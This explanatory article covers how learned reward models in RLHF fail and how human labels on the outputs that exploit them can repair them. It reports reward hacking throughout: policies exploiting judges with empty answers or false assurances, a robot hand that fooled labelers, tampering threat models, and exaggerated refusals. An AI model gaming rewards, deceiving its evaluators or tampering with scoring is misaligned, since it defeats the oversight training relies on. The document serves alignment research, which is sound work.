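# Repairing Reward Models with Human Labels on the Inputs That Break Them

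## How learned reward models work and why training finds their errors

A reward model is a neural network that stands in for human judgment while another AI system, called the policy, is being trained. Developers fit the reward model to human judgments, and it then gives a numerical score to what the policy does. The policy might be a language model that answers questions or a program that moves a simulated robot, and training adjusts it to raise its scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

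Learned reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained on their scores tends to drift toward outputs that they rate far higher than a careful, informed person would. One remedy is to have people judge these outputs, add their judgments to the training data, and retrain the reward model. How well this can work depends on how the mistakes arise.

### From human judgments to a score

Reward models are used mainly because people don't have time to score everything a policy does. A policy that learns by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of short video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, trained a network on the answers, and used the network to score the rest. People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. A typical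 comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Comparisons also help because people can often recognize behavior they could not demonstrate. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

The input to a reward model can be almost any record of behavior, and anything the record leaves out cannot affect the score. For a chatbot, the record is the text of the prompt and response. In the 2017 robot experiments, it was a sequence of observations and actions, which the contractors watched as clips one to two seconds long. For an agent that operates a computer, it could be a log of commands and their results.

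Most reward models learn from comparisons, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to score one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label that marks the better one.

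The usual way to turn pairs into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of a hidden score r:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To fit a reward model for text, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This means maximizing the sum of log P(preferred output beats rejected output) over all the pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers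 at random, because people make mistakes at some rate even when the choice is obvious.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so the data cannot determine their overall level. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. A high score means only that people would probably prefer this output to certain others, and for outputs unlike any in the pairs, that prediction is itself an extrapolation.

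### Training a policy against the score

Policy training runs in a loop. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the policy's distribution of outputs away from its starting point. The training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

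Here x is a prompt, y is an output that π produces for it, E is the average over both, and π_ref is the policy before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outputs of π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability π gives an output and the probability π_ref gives it. It is zero when the two policies agree and is measured in nats. The constant τ sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is imperfect and an unconstrained policy may raise its score by exploiting the imperfections.

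This objective has an exact solution, and the solution shows what becomes of an error:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The score appears in an exponent. If τ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one output by one point, the solution makes that output about 22,000 times as probable, relative to its rivals, as the correct score would have. If the rivals are all equally good, an output that the starting policy would write once in a million tries now turns up about once in fifty. Underrating an output by one point reduces its relative probability by the same factor, so the output almost disappears, and the harm is a missed opportunity. Errors in the two directions therefore do not average out, however well balanced they were in the data.

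### Why accuracy on old data is a poor guide

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an early warning about this problem. Its best-known example is a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The policy steered in circles around a lagoon, repeatedly catching fire, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. The reward there was the game's own score, but the post also discussed learned rewards. Neural networks have adversarial examples, inputs on which they go badly wrong, and these could give a learned reward function "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Because policy optimization searches for high reward, it is partly a search for these regions.

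The usual test of a reward model would not reveal these errors. Developers measure accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model picks the same output as people did, so the result is an average over whatever outputs were collected. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, which can differ a great deal from the collected ones.

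*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two language models that write out a judgment before naming the better response. Their accuracies on three standard benchmarks were within a point of each other. When each supervised the training of the same policy, reward rose steadily in both runs, but in one the policy kept improving on outside tests and in the other it collapsed. The judge whose policy collapsed had more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match a reference judgment, against 40% for the other judge. The paper gives the example of a judge that rightly prefers a sympathetic reply, but does so because of its bulleted list, so a policy could earn reward by adding a list without being sympathetic.

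A more accurate reward model sometimes trains a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that in creative writing, judges that reason before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answer directly trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because the two groups of judges were also trained differently and a neural network rated the final stories, but it is decent evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark, treats a good score as a prerequisite for strong RLHF training but not a guarantee.

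In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which error training will find by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Their judges were language models that checked answers to mathematics problems, and some would accept a lone opening brace as a correct solution. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy came to exploit a flaw, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. The rate of wrong acceptance alone identified the first flaw in only six of those runs. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, more often than a less accurate related judge. Hard problems mattered because honest attempts seldom earn a reward there, so an accepted trick earns more than most other answers.

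The base policy produced the suspect patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data beforehand. Without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. A flaw in the reward model does no harm over that period if the policy never produces responses that trigger it.

Errors in a reward signal can also shape larger systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the GPT-5 series' habit of mentioning goblins to one reward signal, which was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses that didn't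 use the personality. Nobody noticed the bias in the signal until training had amplified it, partly because a single mention of a goblin is harmless.

### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage systematically. Using human labels to track the policy's true quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

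The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The stage after the peak is overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much each step of optimization gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the improvement falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial, but the best-of-n form, which they proposed from data up to n = 1,000, also fit data up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β. More data also helped, though models trained on fewer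 than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending training early would have, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise in a reward model's scores would not explain why true quality falls during training. If each score is true quality plus such noise, selecting high scores selects partly for luck. But when quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in score is still a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that leave the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where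 any reader would find them better.

More labels push the peak higher, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

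where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The reasoning is that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M outputs, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution improves only like the square root of log n. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 moves √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6. By the same rule, ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The predicted dependence on M fitted the measured peaks well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The theory assumes, though, that someone chooses the pairs without regard to which outputs will turn out to matter. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where the labels follow what has been learned so far, to future work.

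Better models still have this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on clinical counseling and on short stories. The reward model's score rose throughout both runs, but on outside benchmarks the counseling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Partly for this reason, developers have moved much of their training to rewards that a program can verify, such as unit tests for code. Preference-based reward models remain useful where no such check exists, as in counseling and fiction.

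### Three sources of a wrong reward

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the judge is right by definition, so a reward can be wrong only if the reward model mispredicts the judge's verdict. They acknowledge that real labels can also fail to match what people want, because people make mistakes when judging. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the labelers' viewpoint and an object, because on a flat image this looked the same as reaching for it. A reward model that favors this behavior predicts the labels correctly but rewards the wrong thing.

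Finally, the system may interfere with the scoring process. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call this reward tampering in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The system could tamper with the human feedback, the reward model's code, the memory that holds the score, or the observation that the reward model receives. Tampering with the observation is called input tampering. Their example is Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. They thought the existing cases of reward tampering were somewhat contrived.

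All three look alike on a training chart, with the score rising as quality falls, but a new human label affects each differently. If the reward model has mispredicted people's judgments, the label supplies the missing information. If the labelers are mistaken, more of their labels will reinforce the mistake. If the policy has falsified the record, a labeler who sees only that record is likely to approve it too. Leike and colleagues held that improving the reward model could in principle deal with every exploitable error in the reward function itself, while tampering might require protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. They were unsure whether such improvement can succeed in practice, and considered this one of the biggest open questions about reward modeling and possibly its greatest weakness.

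## The repair procedure, step by step

When a reward model mispredicts what people would say, the obvious remedy is to ask them and train the model on their answers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) sketched two forms of this idea. One was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which a model fails and then train it on them. They expected this to solve only part of the problem, since a policy can also earn undeserved reward in other ways. For example, their imaginary cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no messes, could close its eyes instead of cleaning.

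The other suggestion from Amodei and colleagues was to make the reward function an agent that looks for situations that the system rates highly but a human labels as bad. Their reason was that a policy actively searches for reward, while an ordinary reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They added that the reward agent would have to be more powerful than the policy, in a sense they called subtle and did not explain.

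Leike and colleagues turned these ideas into something closer to a procedure. They recommended online feedback, which is human labels on the policy's current outputs while it trains, because policies in earlier experiments had exploited reward models that nobody was updating. Online feedback comes only after the policy has done something wrong, so they also wanted labels on outcomes that had not yet happened. They doubted that people could judge computer-generated videos of such outcomes, and thought descriptions in words might work better. Finally, they proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model, as a red team does with an organization's security. A person would review the failures these agents found and add them to the feedback data.

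They warned that this last step, even if it fixes the problem, might require more data than anyone can afford. With unlimited data of the right kind, a large enough reward model could learn the correct reward by memorizing it, like a lookup table. Affordable repair therefore depends on each label correcting the model's reward on many inputs besides the labeled one.

### Finding and confirming a failure

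A failure-inducing input is one that the reward model scores very differently from how a careful, informed person would. A repair round consists of finding such inputs, labeling them, retraining the reward model, and resuming policy training. The round has to start with some reason for suspicion other than a high score, because good outputs also score highly.

One way to choose inputs for labeling is to look for disagreement between reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamples of their data and asked people to label the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this method crude and found that it made results worse in some tasks. It is also poorly suited to catching shared errors, since models trained on much the same data may all overrate the same thing.

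Another approach is to monitor what training reinforces. Every five training steps, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 of the policy's outputs, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt, and look for suspect patterns that recurred across prompts. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained an auditor to use the reward model's internal representations to recognize exploitative responses.

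A person then has to confirm that the score is wrong, because an odd output with a high score may be good. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Labeling that move as an exploit would have taught a reward model to give good play low scores.

Confirmation can take work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code executed before judging it. Annotators could consult language models but not leave the decision to them. Even with care, one person's verdict may not be enough. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected three judgments on each of several hundred pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or vagueness. Their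 agreement figures imply that, among pairs with a majority verdict, the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs and on more than half of the vagueness pairs. The researchers labeled the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

### Choosing a label and a partner

Labelers usually pick the better of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and left the "cannot compare" answers out of the data.

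A repair round needs to distinguish "tie" from "can't tell". If a labeler can't tell whether a suspicious output is good, recording a tie would teach the reward model that it is as good as the other output in the pair, which may be false. Leaving the pair out avoids that error but leaves the wrong score uncorrected, so the round can repair only the failures that people can recognize.

An absolute score, such as 2 out of 10, shows how bad an output is, which a comparison does not, but it requires labelers to share a scale. Liu and colleagues acknowledged evidence that scoring outputs one at a time can work better, but they used comparisons for Skywork-Reward-V2 because they saw no practical way to hold people and language models to the same standard. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, labelers can simply mark an output "wrong" without comparing it to another.

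When the labels are comparisons, what the reward model can learn depends on which outputs are paired. Suppose the model adds an undeserved bonus c to every output that has some feature. If both outputs in a pair have it, their scores are q₁ + c and q₂ + c, and c cancels when the training formula subtracts one from the other, so no number of such pairs will remove the bonus. This is a danger in practice because a policy that has settled on an exploit may use it in nearly all its outputs.

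The remedy is to compare the policy's behavior with behavior from a different source. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this in four simulated tasks, including setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Each task began with a flawed reward function written by hand. The lockdown reward, for example, left out the political downsides of lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. In each round, the researchers trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behavior with that of a separate reference policy, and used preferences between the two to learn a correction to the reward.

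A rival method drew both sides of each comparison from the current policy and picked the pairs for which its models' predictions were most uncertain. Even with the same training objective, it used its comparisons less efficiently in every task except traffic control. The reference policy did not have to be good, and a randomly initialized one also worked. These results are encouraging about how to choose pairs, but the labels came from a simulation with access to the true reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether people could have supplied the labels.

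For a chatbot, the natural comparison is another answer that responds to the same prompt but lacks the suspect feature. This second answer should also be good, because the reward model will learn to reward whatever it contains.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan. One answer gives a wrong figure and adds that the assistant has double-checked every step. Another gives the right figure and no assurance. The reward model scores the first answer 6 and the second 4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers the good answer is

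P = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 4)) = 0.119

A person does prefer it. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so for this pair it is −log 0.119 = 2.13. After retraining, the scores are 3 and 4, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 4)) = 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The loss pushes the good answer's score up and the exploit's score down with equal force, 1 − P. This force falls from 0.88 before retraining to 0.27 after, so the pair has less influence once the reward model ranks it correctly. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 6 for the exploit and 7 for the good answer would give the same loss as 3 and 4. If the reward model reached 6 and 7 by raising only the good answer that the person saw, the exploit would still beat every other good answer scored at 4, and the policy would still gain reward by using it.

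Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by changing the training objective. They kept the original reward function fixed, added a learned correction g to it, and minimized

preference loss + λ₁ · (g² on both sides of pairs already ranked correctly) + λ₂ · (g² on the preferred side of pairs ranked wrongly)

where the second and third terms are averages over pairs. In the loan example, changing the good answer's score now costs something and changing the exploit's score does not, so training mainly lowers the exploit. The middle term discourages changes where the reward function was already right. Both constants shrink over the rounds, in case the original reward also underrates some good behavior. When the researchers removed the two extra terms, performance became less stable and lower on average in all four tasks. The corrected reward had started to overrate the reference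 policy's poor actions, just because they had won comparisons against something worse.

Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for random answers, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05, can also hinder the repair. The allowance is sensible for ordinary data, but it means that a label that strongly contradicts the reward model can be attributed to random answering, which weakens the correction. In the loan example, it reduces the corrective force from 0.88 to 0.60. If the exploit led by six points, the force would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.04, so the worst errors would be the hardest to correct. For failures that several people have confirmed, it makes sense to shrink or drop the allowance.

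### Dilution and reweighting

One corrected pair has little effect by itself, and even a large batch can be small next to the original data. If a developer adds 1,000 new pairs to 50,000 old ones, the new pairs make up about 2% of the total. Their share of the loss is larger at first because the reward model gets them badly wrong. If the old pairs have an average loss of 0.4 and the new ones 2.13, the new pairs contribute almost 10% of the total loss. That share falls as the model improves on them.

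Dilution does the most harm when the flaw came from the old data. Suppose that in 12,000 of the old pairs, only one answer contained an assurance of having double-checked, and that this answer won 9,000 times. A reward model with the assurance as its only input would give it a bonus of log(9,000/3,000), or 1.10 points. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the answer with the assurance loses would reduce the bonus only to log(9,000/4,000), or 0.81, so most of the flaw would remain.

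The developer can give the new pairs more weight, either by multiplying their loss or by showing them to the model more often. If each one counts six times, the wins and losses balance at 9,000 each and the bonus disappears. But some of the 9,000 wins may have been deserved, for instance where an assistant had run the code it vouched for, and the reweighting makes the model value those answers less than the people who judged them did. If 5% of the new labels are wrong, the reweighting also gives those 50 labels the influence of 300. And a network trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 pairs may memorize them without learning what they have in common.

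Reweighting isn't always necessary. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution and accept or reject it. Many judges accepted empty responses such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 20,000 questions from a training set of 160,000, had a language model begin a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labeled it as wrong. They then trained a judge on all 180,000 examples, weighted equally. The additions made up about 11% of the data and worked very well on the flaw they were meant to fix. Nobody had to check each label, though, because a first sentence that only restates the task is almost never a correct solution.

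### What the new pairs must contain

A reward model can generalize from a label on one exploit in many ways. In the loan example, the proper repair is for it to learn to penalize wrong figures, but it might instead learn to penalize assurances or long answers about loans.

A simplified model shows which further pairs would settle the matter. Let an answer's score be a if it is correct, plus b if it contains an assurance. The original comparison sets a correct answer without an assurance against a wrong answer with one, and it requires only that a be greater than b. A strongly negative b would satisfy this even if the model gave correctness no weight at all. Two other kinds of pair narrow it down:

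| Pair | Person's judgment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain, against wrong with an assurance | The first is better | a > b |
| Correct with an assurance, against wrong and plain | The first is better | a + b > 0 |
| Correct with an assurance, against correct and plain | Equally good | b = 0 |

The second and third rows are close contrasts, pairs in which the surface feature appears without the flaw. The only solution that fits both these pairs and the original comparison gives correctness a positive value. The pairs should also vary in subject, length and style, with false assurances about tax, medicine and computer code as well as loans. Otherwise the correction may apply only to questions about loans.

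Repairs that lack close contrasts can overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned existing reward models with 500 to 1,500 pairs for each repair. They had a language model rewrite a rejected answer to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, then paired it with the answer people had preferred. The feature therefore always appeared in the rejected answer. Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery.

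Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these rises to overcorrection, because the original models had favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often than people did. With 100 test pairs per feature, both rises are small enough to be due to chance. But one would expect overcorrection from data in which the better answer never contains a list.

Contrasts are harder to build for a feature that nobody has noticed. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied real qualities instead. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one quality, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible. They also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labeled them as ties. Neither answer is useful there, so whatever makes the reward model prefer one is probably superficial. They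 kept only the synthetic pairs that an existing reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, which is encouraging but only a rough guide to policy training.

Variety can also come from existing data. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues found human-labeled pairs that their Skywork reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each from a large public pool. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, guided by human-labeled examples, so one human judgment affected several training pairs. But the search matched pairs by conversation and by descriptions of what a good answer needs, not by the flaw in the misjudged response. It would find more questions like the one about the loan, and could miss false assurances on other subjects.

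### Retraining, testing and resuming

The developer can retrain the reward model from its original starting point on all the data, or fine-tune the current one on the new pairs. Zhao and colleagues retrained, which lets the model learn old and new examples together but requires repeating the full training run. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but a model fine-tuned only on exploits may get worse at scoring ordinary outputs. To guard against this, Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in 250 ordinary examples for two of their five features. Average scores on RewardBench stayed about the same for all five.

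A repaired model should be tested on failures kept out of the training data and on ordinary inputs. The held-out failures should differ in kind from the training examples, because a model could pass a test of near-copies by memorization. Zhao and colleagues kept their ten test phrases out of the 20,000 added examples. A judge trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples accepted these phrases 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% in the worst case. For the repaired judge, the rates were 0.1% and 2.9%. The repaired judge had not simply become more likely to reject everything, since its agreement with human judges was almost unchanged and its accuracy fell by half a point on one outside benchmark and rose by two points on another.

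A reward model can pass both tests and still fail. If it makes no mistakes on 300 held-out failures, its true error rate on inputs of that kind could easily be as high as 1%, and training will push the policy toward the remaining errors. The policy may also exploit errors of a kind the test never covered. When Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs built from known exploits to 30,000 original ones, accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 78.5%, but most of the exploits the policy then found were new.

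Before policy training resumes, the developer should check the scale of the new scores, because retraining can change their overall level and spread. If every gap between scores doubles while the KL penalty keeps the same constant τ, the penalty is effectively half as strong, and the policy will move further from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also preferred training algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, because policy training, human labeling and reward-model fitting all ran at the same time, with each supplying the next.

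## Labeling the failures that policy training produces

The simplest way to find a reward model's errors is to train a policy against it and then have people label the policy's outputs. Nobody has to guess which inputs will fail, and every label applies to something the policy does. The drawback is that the policy has already been rewarded for an exploit by the time a person sees it, so the new label has to help reverse the learned behavior as well as correct the reward model's score.

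### Labels during training and labels before it

In one variant of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. A program generated the labels from each task's true reward, so they contained no mistakes. The policies did poorly. As they changed, they reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a table tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A plausible reason is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained few examples of scoring.

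In the full method, the labeling rate was inversely proportional to the number of training steps completed. Each doubling of training time therefore brought about the same number of labels, whether from 1 million to 2 million steps or from 10 million to 20 million. This schedule gave the reward model a good start and still left labels for situations that the policy reached late. On Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on the first labels before policy training began, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. About 5,000 labels would cost only $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

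Picking the pairs on which several reward models disagreed had backfired in some of these tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) later found that it brought no improvement and slowed down the updates, so they chose pairs at random.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran the clearest early test of what happens when the labels stop. Their policies for nine Atari games started by imitating a human player, then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model received up to 6,800 labels. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the policies trained with live labels in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and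 Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed.

Each of these reward models had just trained a successful policy. But its labels came from clips of that policy's own progress, and a new policy can take a different path and reach loopholes that no label covers. Success with one policy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to reuse to train another.

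With live labels, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They attributed this difference to people being able to label an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the policy's behavior, and concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games.

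Most of their labels, however, came from a program that knew the true score. When contractors supplied the labels, the policies did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy got stuck repeating something useless.

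### How common an exploit has to be

Random selection catches some exploits much more easily than others. Suppose a share f of the policy's outputs contains an exploit, and each pair consists of two random outputs. The chance that exactly one of the two contains it is

2f(1 − f)

Only pairs in which exactly one output contains the exploit can remove its undeserved bonus, because the bonus cancels when both outputs have it. If the exploit appears in 1% of outputs, about 2% of pairs are useful. That share rises to 50% when half the outputs contain the exploit and falls back to 2% when 99% do. Labels on the current policy's outputs are therefore most informative while an exploit is spreading, and much less so once nearly every output contains it. A developer who collects labels too rarely could miss the useful period.

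### Refreshing the data for a chatbot

Chatbot developers have usually collected labels in rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of training data there. They responded by training the best policy they could, asking crowdworkers to compare its answers, mixing the new comparisons with the old ones, and training a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data. They then repeated the cycle. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that both this project and Meta's Llama 2 typically completed a cycle about once a week. Llama 2 also kept its original 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout.

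Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this process, but those policies had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with the same settings. The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from older models. The second's was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from the older models, best-of-n sampling and recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

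This is good evidence that labels on a recent policy's answers are more useful than the same number of labels on older ones. It is less direct evidence about repair, because the test measured general helpfulness, not whether particular exploits disappeared. The crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

Each round also makes the next one harder. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of test pairs from the older models, 70% from best-of-n sampling, and 67% from the recent policies. Bai and colleagues think this is because good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. If so, the same number of labels will tend to bring smaller gains in later rounds.

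Policy training also narrows the range of answers, which leaves less variety to compare. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting data from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. Mixing versions can also help with exploits. If one version uses an exploit in 5% of its answers and another in 95%, and a pair has one answer from each, exactly one of the two answers will use the exploit about 90% of the time. For two answers from the same version, the figure is under 10%.

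New labels can't help if crowdworkers are asked the wrong question. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When crowdworkers compared answers to harmful requests, they had been asked to pick the *more harmful* one. The data therefore taught the reward model what to avoid, but very little about what an excellent answer looks like. A flat refusal already scored near the top, and more comparisons of this kind would not have separated it from a thoughtful explanation of why the request was harmful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts in policy training. For later work, they planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best answer instead.

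### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

None of these experiments tracked overoptimization from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this with a gold reward model in place of people. Each round of their algorithm had five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labels the better answer in each pair.
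3. The new pairs, combined in some way with those of earlier rounds, train a new reward model, which always starts from the same base model.
4. The reward models so far are combined into the reward function for this round.
5. A policy trains against this function for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty whose constant τ is only 0.0001.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds (one had only four). Every 300 steps, they scored the policy with the gold model on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They compared several options for steps 3 to 5:

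| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; mean of all the models' scores; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference between the latest model, the mean and averaged weights at the smaller size |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the latest policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The original policy did best |

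In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that distance with all three ways of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling had the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats.

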